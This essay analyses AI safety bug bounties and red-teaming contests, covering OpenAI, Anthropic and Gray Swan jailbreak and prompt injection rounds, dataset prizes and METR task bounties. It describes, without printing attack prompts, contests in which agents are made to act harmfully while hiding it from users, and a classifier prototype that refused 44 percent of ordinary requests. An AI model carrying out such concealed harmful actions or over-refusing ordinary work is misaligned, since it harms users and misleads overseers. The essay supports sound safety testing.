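A published reward is an incentive only if the hunter expects to receive it. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad et al., 2023) reports what hunters like and dislike about bounties. It draws on a survey of 56 people to collect possible factors, a second survey of 159 people to rate them, and 24 interviews to explore the reasons. Communication problems, such as slow replies and disputes with sponsors, were the most serious difficulty.

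If a hunter thinks she has only a 60 percent chance of being paid fairly, a $5,000 reward is worth $3,000 to her. She would then be more likely to take the finding elsewhere or not write it up. She wouldn't wait for a better offer from the same sponsor, because she would discount that one too. This is a prediction from the formula, since Akgul and colleagues recorded hunters' complaints but did not count the findings that hunters kept back.

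Confidentiality terms can keep a finding hidden even after someone reports it. Many sponsors forbid researchers to publish without permission, sometimes for good reason, since publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk. Suppose a conference talk about a flaw would bring a researcher $4,000 worth of future work. A $3,000 bounty that permanently bans publication leaves her worse off than giving the talk. If the ban ends after 90 days, she can collect the bounty and still give the talk.

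Most bounty hunters may not much mind a ban on publishing what they find. Akgul and colleagues found that reputation was one of the hunters' least important motives, well behind money and learning. Academic safety researchers depend more on publishing, so a sponsor should expect to pay them more for secrecy.

### OpenAI raises its rewards

In November 2026 OpenAI made several changes to its security bounty that bear on the decision to wait. Pogorelec reported that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional critical findings stayed at $100,000 before bonuses, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

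Anybody who sees an increase of this size coming has a strong reason to wait. If a reward is about to quadruple, waiting pays as long as the hunter has more than a 25 percent chance of still being first. If the reward for an exceptional finding would rise from $100,000 to the full $172,000, she would need a 58 percent chance.

OpenAI will also pay the new rates for reports still awaiting a decision. For findings it had already paid for in the previous 30 days, it will add the difference between the old award and the new one.

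Suppose a hunter has found a flaw that would earn $5,000 today. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that rewards will quadruple next month, which makes the expected reward $12,500. She also sees a 10 percent risk that someone else will report the flaw first if she waits. If the sponsor doesn't top up earlier payments when rewards rise, reporting now earns $5,000, while waiting is worth 0.9 × $12,500, or $11,250. If she can count on a top-up, reporting now is worth $12,500 and she has no reason to wait.

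With the top-up, OpenAI is paying more for reports it already has, but this could encourage hunters to report promptly before the next rate increase instead of waiting for it. OpenAI announced the top-up together with the new rates, so it came too late to persuade anyone who had been waiting for them. It will help in future only if hunters expect OpenAI to do the same again, and a permanent promise in the rules would be more convincing.

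Thirty days is also too short to protect a hunter who expects higher rewards in six months, unless OpenAI takes about five months to decide on her report. Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000* described an earlier increase, in March 2025, when the highest reward had been $20,000. Someone who has seen two large increases announced 19 months apart may well expect a third. At a 5 percent monthly risk, a flaw has a 38 percent chance of lasting another 19 months, so waiting that long for a fourfold increase would still earn more on average than reporting now, but it would not at a 10 percent risk.

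OpenAI can make holding back a flaw riskier by looking harder for flaws itself, because a hunter can no longer save a flaw once someone else has found it. Its engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws, according to Pogorelec. In November 2026, OpenAI announced plans for a security sprint in which outside researchers would use the models to attack its systems.

The new loyalty programme has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. This should discourage hunters from selling elsewhere, because a sale doesn't help them move up. It could also affect the order in which they report flaws. A hunter with a $20,000 flaw might need one more small report to reach a tier that adds 10 percent. Holding the large flaw back for a week would then gain her $2,000. If the risk of losing it that week is 2 percent, the delay costs her only about $400 on average.

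Short campaigns with their own bonus pools are more likely to cause withholding. OpenAI tried limited-time bonuses in 2025. Neowin reported that they would run until April 30 and cover certain flaws in access control, the part of a system that decides who may see or do what. A hunter who had found such a flaw in February would have gained by keeping it until the campaign began. The campaigns announced in 2026 are for newly launched features, so hunters have less opportunity to collect flaws in advance. A hunter could still delay a report after the launch if she expected a campaign to follow.

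OpenAI's jailbreak campaigns create a similar temptation because each one covers a particular model. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that met their conditions. A tester who discovers a promising method between campaigns could save it for the next model, though new safeguards may block it before then or someone else may claim the prize first. If her chance of winning is 10 percent, waiting is worth $2,500 on average. A sponsor that paid more than that for jailbreaks all year round would give her a reason to report at once.

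## Do prizes work for adversarial testing of AI models?

Prizes have produced tens of thousands of successful attacks on AI models, often for a few dollars each. Prizes have been much less useful for showing whether a model is safe, because an unclaimed reward is weak evidence of safety unless the sponsor knows how hard capable people tried to win it.

### Anthropic's universal jailbreak rounds

In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company kept the round invite-only at first to refine its process and give entrants timely feedback.

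The safeguards were classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Roughly 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They had to find one method that made the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, and for most of the round entrants could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

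Entrants sent 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report had more than five. They estimate that entrants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour.

Anthropic also paid for some findings it hadn't asked for. One entrant's apparent universal jailbreak was really an installation error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (very roughly a hundred words) after a classifier had flagged its answer. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the marking scheme. A long answer full of loosely related technical detail could pass without being much use to an attacker, so part of the $95,000 paid for finding weaknesses in the grading.

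The prototype was also too strict to use, because it would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. Its resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of how well a version that customers would tolerate would hold up.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-protected model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Anthropic offered no cash at first, but two days in it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed all eight, all on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised, and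 paid the other 335 participants nothing.

The public's success in a week, after invited experts had failed over two months, is weak evidence for public challenges. The public round had fewer questions on a narrower subject, and an automated grader gave entrants instant feedback as often as they liked. The effect of the cash, which was added late, is also unclear. It may have attracted the people who won, or they may have needed six days with or without it.

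By May 2025 the top reward had risen to $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). That round was again invite-only, and its participants then moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has also had help from outside its bounty programmes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers the next generation of classifiers, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, as well as red teamers supported by HackerOne.

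### What OpenAI and Google pay for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as paying for universal jailbreaks. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu had nothing comparable. OpenAI started its own bounty that month.

| Programme | Start | Top reward | Who could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, unreleased classifiers | August 2024 | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
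| Anthropic, public challenge | February 2025 | $20,000 | Anyone |
| Anthropic, updated classifiers | May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| OpenAI, biology, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $25,000, then $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | $7,500 | Anyone |

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user, to answer all of the bounty's ten questions with a single prompt. It offered another $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI repeated these terms for GPT-5 that autumn. For GPT-5.5, it cut the number of questions to five.

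In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*). Applicants describe their experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a nondisclosure agreement. A continuing programme leaves fewer gaps between campaigns during which a tester might hold back a method. But OpenAI also doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 with 18 days of testing left, so anyone who had held back a jailbreak since the spring gained $25,000 by waiting.

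OpenAI's public programme, described in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), asks mainly for reports of failures in agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing or sending email. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. To qualify, such an attack has to work at least 50 percent of the time. General jailbreaks are out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI decides the reward amounts, up to a maximum of $7,500 for severe and consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear suggestions for fixing them.

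The 50 percent rule makes reports easy to check, since a few reruns will usually show whether a result was a fluke. But it excludes attacks that would worry a user. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and someone who plants instructions on a busy web page may get thousands of attempts. A sponsor could instead accept a lower success rate for attacks that cause serious harm, and rerun them more times to confirm the result. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, OpenAI's detailed rules allow for less reliable attacks with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a one-off.

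The same critique describes Google's bounty, whose scope resembles OpenAI's. Google pays up to $20,000 for problems such as an AI system that takes harmful actions on an attacker's behalf or leaks a user's private data or its own parameters. It pays nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. Both companies therefore publicly offer rewards for failures that engineers can fix one at a time. OpenAI says it excludes forbidden content because it is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". That is a fair description of the engineering problem, but the exclusion leaves a member of the public who finds a dangerous jailbreak with no open bounty at either company to submit it to.

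### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, a security company, runs red-teaming contests on its Arena platform. The first contest, in September 2024, offered $40,000 for attacks on 25 models, according to *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* by Croft, an entrant.

The contest that followed in March and April 2025 was much larger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants attacked 22 anonymous models in 44 scenarios, such as making a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. AI judges gave instant verdicts, and experts from the British and American institutes heard appeals, so the companies did not judge attacks on their own models.

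*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 contest entrants made about 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of task. *Results Snapshot* (Gray Swan, 2025) counts 161 prize winners, or roughly one entrant in 12. The prize pool was $171,800, or about $2.77 per successful attack.

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a three-week prompt injection contest with a $40,000 prize pool. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and then gave its user no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 chats from 464 participants. The participants submitted 67,634 of these chats for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which works out to $4.63 in prize money per success. The share of chats that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to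 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are useful mainly for comparing models. They don't measure how often real attackers would succeed, because entrants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, and the organisers asked companies to turn off any extra filters around their models.

Successful attacks also differ in value. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, and they worked 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One successful attack on the strongest model may therefore be worth more to a sponsor than dozens on a weak one.

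The number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the contest closed. Entrants hadn't run out of attacks that worked, though many were variations on the same idea.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest every few months. In October 2026 it opened a redesigned Arena with a $300,000 challenge (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as production agents, the kind that customers use, so this contest should come closer to real conditions than the earlier ones.

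Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models. In 2024 the targets were chatbots that broke easily, and the best entrant was a lawyer from Melbourne with a knack for it. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill. Arena's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people engaged.

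His remark is plausible, but the published counts can't confirm it. The spring 2025 contest drew almost 2,000 people and the one that winter drew 464, but the winter prizes were smaller, and both contests drew about 12 entrants per $1,000 of prize money. A headcount also doesn't show how many entrants were skilled. In the winter contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so losing 20 of them could matter more than losing 400 others.

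If skilled testers are scarce, a larger prize can attract experts from other work, as Google's higher rewards seem to have done, but it can't turn beginners into experts in three weeks. Gray Swan has added training certificates, a route into paid testing, and year-round challenges for beginners. Fredrikson thinks a nontechnical undergraduate could become fairly competent without years of experience.

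OpenAI tried a more open-ended contest on Kaggle in August 2025. It offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in its model gpt-oss-20b. Each entrant could submit up to five, and a panel of experts judged them. Unlike Gray Swan's entrants, who knew which behaviour they had to produce, Kaggle's had to decide for themselves what would count as a serious flaw. This format suits a sponsor who doesn't yet know which flaws to look for, but the panel has to compare very different discoveries. Secrecy would have achieved little, since anyone could download the model and study it.

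### How the pay rules steer effort

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the organisers divided the $171,800. Each person could count only one "break" (a successful attack) per behaviour on each model.

| What earned money | Amount | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the most behaviours, with ties going to the fastest | $86,000 | Breadth and speed |
| A share of a fixed pool for every break | $45,000 | Volume |
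| Being first to break all of a week's behaviours on one model | $25,800 | Racing to new targets |
| Finding harmless requests that models refuse | $10,000 | Checking for excessive caution |
| A newcomer's first break | $5,000 | Recruitment |

Each behaviour counted only once per model, which pushed entrants towards harder targets because they soon had nothing left to score on an easy model. Entrants held 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1.6 percent of attempts succeeded, and 76,228 with Llama 3.3 70B, where 6.5 percent did.

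The top five entrants seem to have run out of targets. They all finished with 924 breaks (44 behaviours times 21 models), so speed decided who got $2,000 and who got $1,000. Paying for speed is useful if the sponsor wants to know how quickly a model will fail after release, but it encourages entrants to use methods they already know when a slower search might find a new one.

Paying per break also rewards reusing the same attack. One attack in the contest worked, with small changes, on 58 percent of the behaviours for one model, which would be about 25 paid breaks from one idea. The fixed pool protected the sponsors' budget, but it meant that an entrant's pay per break fell as other entrants succeeded more. In the rules' example, 3,000 breaks would earn $5 each, and at the limit of 15,000 they would earn $1 each.

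Prizes for the first person to break a model get new models tested early, but they offer little to someone who starts late. Each week's targets appeared at 1 p.m. Eastern time on a Saturday, so the prizes favoured people who were free that afternoon.

The $10,000 prize for harmless requests corrects a bias in all the other prizes. A model that refused every request would be useless, but nobody could break it, so a sponsor that paid only for breaks might mistake it for the best model.

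Testers who pursue a bounty that pays only for a universal jailbreak must search deeply, at a high risk of earning nothing. An expert who would need 100 hours and puts her chance of success at 5 percent has an expected pay of $12.50 an hour for a $25,000 prize and $25 an hour for a $50,000 prize. Both figures are lower if a rival might get there first. Partial payments reduce the risk of earning nothing. Anthropic's first round paid on a rising scale, while OpenAI has said only that it may give smaller awards for partial success.

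Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection applies more to how Anthropic presented the result than to how it paid entrants, because they earned money for getting the model to answer some of the questions, and Sharma and colleagues published the partial scores.

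Paying only the first winner is also a problem, because a second universal jailbreak that works differently is just as dangerous. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the finder of the second had no claim to the main prize. In its announcement of the continuing programme, OpenAI offers $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak" and doesn't say that only the first qualifies, so it may now pay for more than one.

### Vetting and secrecy

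A sponsor has good reasons to choose its testers and keep their results private, since a published jailbreak for biological weapons questions could help someone build a weapon. Some testing also requires access that the public should not have. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards, using vetted testers who sign nondisclosure agreements.

Patrick Levermore raised this concern in 2023, before any of the programmes above existed. In *AI Safety Bounties*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he wrote that bounties were worth trying but warned that the risk of accidents and of spreading harmful knowledge might outweigh the benefits as models became more capable. The companies' later choices fit his warning. They have mostly kept biology and chemistry bounties private and opened contests about misbehaving agents to everyone.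 The main exception is Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons, where the winning methods worked on a demonstration system that closed the same week.

Vetting can also exclude good testers. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 was open to people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosecurity, which might well have excluded the Melbourne lawyer before he started winning. But inactivity may reduce participation more than selection does. In 2024, Anthropic invited about half of its applicants, and fewer than half of those invited became active. A sponsor that wants 200 active testers should probably invite at least 400.

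Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company pays fairly, and it leaves testers without work they can show to an employer. Partial disclosure, as in Gray Swan's contests, could be a compromise. Entrants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended. After the prompt injection contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and gave the two government institutes all the attacks. It published only 95, all on an open model, and none of them worked on the companies' closed models. A similar rule for biology could let testers publish their scores, and later a general account of their work, while keeping the prompts private.

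### What an unclaimed bounty proves

Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model has a certain serious flaw. It offers a bounty, and nobody claims it. If p is the sponsor's first estimate and d is the chance that someone would have claimed the bounty if the flaw were real, the new estimate is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

If a model is thought to have a 50 percent chance of containing a particular flaw, and a contest turns up no report of it, the estimate should fall. It falls to 17 percent if the contest had an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw if it existed, but only to 44 percent if that chance was 20 percent.

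| Chance that someone would claim a real flaw | Estimate after silence, starting at 50% | Estimate after silence, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 5% | 31% |

For jailbreaks, it may be more sensible to start by assuming a 90 percent chance that a system has a flaw. Entrants broke every model in both of the large Gray Swan contests, and the public broke Anthropic's system within a week. With that starting point, even a very thorough search that found nothing would leave about a one-in-three chance that a flaw remains.

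A real flaw leads to a claim only if somebody finds it, decides to report it and persuades the sponsor to accept the report. If the chances of these steps are 50, 80 and 80 percent, the flaw has only a 32 percent chance of leading to a claim. A low reward or a strict confidentiality agreement reduces the first two chances, and a demanding reproducibility rule reduces the third.

The number of hours spent testing helps us estimate how likely testers are to find a flaw. If each hour has the same chance of success, a flaw that takes 5,000 hours to find on average has a 61 percent chance of turning up in the 4,720 hours of Anthropic's first round. One that takes 50,000 hours has a 9 percent chance. If we start with a 50 percent chance that the flaw exists, finding nothing would lower that to 28 percent for the easier flaw and 48 percent for the harder one. So the first round was reasonable evidence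 against easy universal jailbreaks of that prototype, but almost no evidence against very hard ones, and a well-funded attacker might be able to spend 50,000 hours looking for one.

Anthropic's public challenge shows the risk of ending a contest early. After five days, Anthropic could have truthfully announced that hundreds of people had failed, but two days later the challenge had four winners.

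A sponsor can also measure d more directly by planting a known weakness in the test system and seeing whether anyone reports it. Anthropic did this by accident with its installation error, which at least one entrant found. One case can't give a reliable rate, but a sponsor that planted ten weaknesses of varying difficulty would have a rough idea of what its testers were missing.

When a bounty programme pays only a few small rewards, or none at all, the models may be robust or the programme may be working badly. According to the June 2026 critique, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders can't tell whether its decisions are fair. The critique's author nevertheless thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's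 systems were already mostly robust. Other possible explanations are that too few people knew about the programme, or that OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly to save money.

Six rewards is low compared with OpenAI's older security bounty, which had rewarded 409 flaws in about three years, or nearly 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the safety programme is much narrower, and it is unclear when it began. The critique dates it from July 2025, while OpenAI announced it publicly in March 2026. Six rewards in three months would be a slow start, but six in eleven months would suggest that hardly anyone was looking or that OpenAI was accepting very few reports. The charitable explanation could still be right, but to test it we would need to know how many reports OpenAI received and why it turned the others down.

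A sponsor that wants people to treat an unclaimed bounty as evidence of safety should therefore publish how many people were active, what counted as active, how many hours they spent, and how much of the work the busiest few did. It should also publish how many reports it received, accepted and rejected, why it rejected them, the best partial result, and the total it paid. Readers also need the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the dates, and the standard for success. A sponsor can release all of this without revealing how any attack works. Sharma and colleagues published most of it for Anthropic's first round. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, its announcement didn't include the number of testers, their hours, or whether anyone had won.

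## Do prizes work for datasets and evaluations?

Prizes have produced datasets that researchers went on to use, but the sponsors had to do a lot of checking and repair themselves. A dataset is harder to judge than a jailbreak, which a sponsor can rerun to see whether it works. A dataset's value depends on whether its answers are right, its questions cover the behaviour it is supposed to measure, and its scores will still differ between models in two years, and a judge can't see much of that in one entry.

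Judges can easily miss wrong answers in a dataset. If 2 percent of the answers in a dataset of 1,000 questions are wrong and a judge checks 50 at random, there is a 36 percent chance that all 50 are right. Gaps in coverage are harder to notice, because a sample contains only what the author thought to include.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually get better at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more data. In 2022 researchers working with FAR.AI offered $250,000 in prizes for exceptions, which they called inverse scaling. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* called for text tasks on which larger models do worse. The researchers suspected that such a trend often meant training was teaching models something their developers didn't intend. They also hoped that a concrete problem would bring newcomers into alignment research.

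| Prize | Amount each | Number offered | Number awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | $5,000 | 10 | 11 |

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules and results. Each entry needed at least 300 examples, and the organisers recommended about 1,000. Entrants had to explain why their task mattered and plot the scores of GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers supplied the code for this and paid for access to the models when entrants had no other funding. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, offered $500 worth of labelling to the first ten entrants who asked.

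A panel scored entries on criteria including the strength of the trend, the harm that failure could cause, novelty and coverage. Entrants could have skewed their results, deliberately or not, by keeping only examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong, so the organisers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind.

Entries with wrong answer keys were another danger. McKenzie and colleagues point out that simple true-or-false questions with the answers swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling, because better models would disagree with the key more often. They had crowd workers answer at least 50 questions from each winning task, and the workers agreed with the entrants' answers 98 to 100 percent of the time.

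The contest ran from June to October 2022 in two rounds, so that people could improve their entries after the first. The organisers awarded four third prizes from 50 entries in the first round and seven from 49 in the second, for a total of 11, one above the planned limit. Two first-round winners also expanded their datasets. Nobody won a larger prize. To win the grand prize, a task had to show inverse scaling on every model tested and have very convincing implications for safety. McKenzie and colleagues thought that many entries had not shown serious enough consequences in the real world.

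The organisers therefore awarded $55,000 of the $250,000. Pull funding is supposed to protect a sponsor in this way, but entrants could not know precisely in advance how much harm a task had to demonstrate to earn $100,000.

One winning task, Memo Trap, asks a model to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to finish it with "fonder". Another winning task tests whether a model follows an instruction hidden in text that it has been told only to copy or capitalise.

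The organisers published all 11 datasets under an open licence. They contain 37,524 examples, at about $1.47 of prize money each. But more than half of the examples come from one task about rounding numbers, so the count is a poor measure of coverage.

A dataset can have accurate labels and still be a poor test, as the Modus Tollens task shows. It has 1,236 questions about whether a conclusion follows from two statements, and crowd workers agreed with 98.8 percent of the answers they checked. However, the correct answer to every question is yes, so a model can score 100 percent by always answering yes, or zero by always answering no, without doing any logic. Most of the models scored close to 100 percent or zero. The task was submitted in the second and final round, so the reviewers had no chance to request some questions whose answer was no.

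### When larger models reversed the trend

The first follow-up came within weeks of the contest's end. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. In the paper's final results, scores fell steadily with model size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt, scores on those four tasks no longer fell steadily either. The paper's first version had changed some of the contest's prompts, but these results use the originals.

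Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier task that resembles the real one. A small model asked what a beagle is *not* a type of answers at random. A medium-sized model has learned that beagles are dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it answers "dog". A large enough model might account for the "not" and answer correctly.

The reversals were incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues reply that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but did worse than chance on Memo Trap. On the hidden-instruction task, by contrast, models improved up to a certain size and then got worse.

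The contest's private models were good protection against a quirk of GPT-3, but tests on 2022 models could not show how a larger model would behave. A sponsor who pays for a pattern found in current models may find that it doesn't hold in later ones. The pattern can still be worth $5,000, because these tasks helped researchers discover that trends can change direction as models grow, which is useful to anyone who forecasts the behaviour of future models from today's.

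A sponsor who wants a dataset to remain a useful warning sign as new models come out could pay $2,000 when it accepts the dataset and $3,000 if the trend the dataset shows holds on models released over the next year. The entrant can't control what those models do, so the first payment has to make the work worthwhile on its own. The sponsor could also award small prizes immediately and wait a year before awarding a large one.

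### Humanity's Last Exam

In late 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, offered $500,000 for exam questions that the best models could not answer. The resulting test, Humanity's Last Exam, measures expert knowledge and reasoning. It doesn't measure whether a model is safe, but safety researchers also want to know how capable models are.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, the organisers were the judges and their decisions were final. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The first public release had 3,000 questions, so more than 80 percent of them won no money. Many contributors must have cared about the authorship, the challenge or a chance at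 the larger prizes.

Software tested each question on several leading models before any person reviewed it, and authors couldn't submit questions that the models answered correctly. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Expert reviewers then graded these, and the organisers reduced them to the 3,000 in the release, according to Scale AI. But Phan and colleagues didn't require reviewers to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes, and many questions were too specialised for anyone to check that fast.

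FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later used AI analysis and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse concluded about 29 percent of the answers were incorrect or misleading when compared with published literature. FutureHouse blamed the test's incentives and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

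The organisers responded with audits of their own. In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers overall and 18 percent in a subset on health and science. The health and science figure rises to 25 percent if a single dissenting expert makes a question count as disputed, which they say is close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between their 18 percent and FutureHouse's 29 percent may therefore come from the counting rule. Experts can also be mistaken, so none of these figures is exactly an error rate, but even the lowest is too high for a test meant to distinguish between models near the top of the scale.

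After the release, the organisers had already run a bug bounty, in which the public could report faulty questions, and cut the public set to 2,500 questions. They also kept a private set to check whether models had simply learned the public questions, and started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating. A bounty works well for finding errors because the sponsor can check each report separately. But it probably works best on errors that a reader can spot quickly, and the later audits suggest that many errors remained.

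### How a failure filter collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because it is hard or because its official answer is wrong, and a filter that keeps the questions models fail will keep both kinds. Suppose people submit 10,000 questions and 5 percent have wrong official answers. If models answer 80 percent of the 9,500 sound questions correctly, the other 1,900 pass the filter. A model matches a wrong official answer only by making the same mistake. If we assume this happens 5 percent of the time, 475 of the 500 faulty questions pass. Faulty questions were 5 percent of those submitted but are 20 percent of those that pass.

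| Sound questions that models answer correctly | Sound questions that pass | Faulty questions that pass | Wrong answers after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |

As models improve, the filter lets through fewer sound questions but still nearly all the faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises. A sponsor who repeated this with much stronger models and the same authors could end up with a dataset in which half the questions were faulty.

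If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam had wrong answers, then under the same assumptions, roughly a quarter of the 13,000 surviving questions would have been faulty before expert review. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows the original error rate and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question.

Ambiguous questions get through in a similar way. If a question has two defensible answers and the author has only one in mind, a model that gives the other is marked wrong. An author whose question is too easy can reword it until the models miss it, and may make it less clear without noticing, because the models' failure looks the same whether the question is difficult or confusing.

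Reviewers would have to remove 375 of the 475 faulty questions, or 79 percent, without rejecting any sound ones, to bring the 80 percent case back down to 5 percent wrong answers. The Inverse Scaling Prize had the same problem but could fix it much more cheaply, because crowd workers could easily answer its questions, whereas specialist questions need expert reviewers. Having two experts each spend an hour on every one of the 3,000 questions in the first release of Humanity's Last Exam would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour, more than the whole prize pool.

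A sponsor can spend less on checking by having an expert start with the questions where several strong models independently give the same answer, one that differs from the author's. The expert should answer these questions without seeing the author's solution, since a confident explanation can make a wrong answer look right.

### METR's task bounties

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, bought evaluation tasks with a standing bounty. The tasks were meant to test, for example, whether an agent could find security flaws in a network or copy itself onto a new server. METR's call for tasks, *Bounty*, asked separately for ideas, detailed specifications and tested implementations. Each task had to take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some would take more than 20. METR also had to trust that an agent failed because it lacked the ability, not because the task had a bug.

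METR's *Introduction* to the programme offered $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task, so a 20-hour task would earn $6,000. Task writers didn't have to beat anyone, so they could estimate their pay before they started. Paying by length encouraged the long tasks that METR wanted, but it also gave writers a reason to add tedious steps. METR could confirm the length only by having skilled people attempt the task, which is expensive for long tasks.

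METR has since indefinitely paused new submissions to the bounty. The pause doesn't necessarily mean the bounty failed, since METR may have had enough tasks or found it easier to write them itself. In 2025 it used a suite of 170 tasks to estimate the length of tasks AI agents could complete, but it is unclear how many of the 170 came from the bounty.

Such tasks also become outdated quickly. METR estimated that the length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has since increased. Even at the old rate, agents would go from two-hour to 20-hour tasks in just under two years.

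### SafeBench and work that already existed

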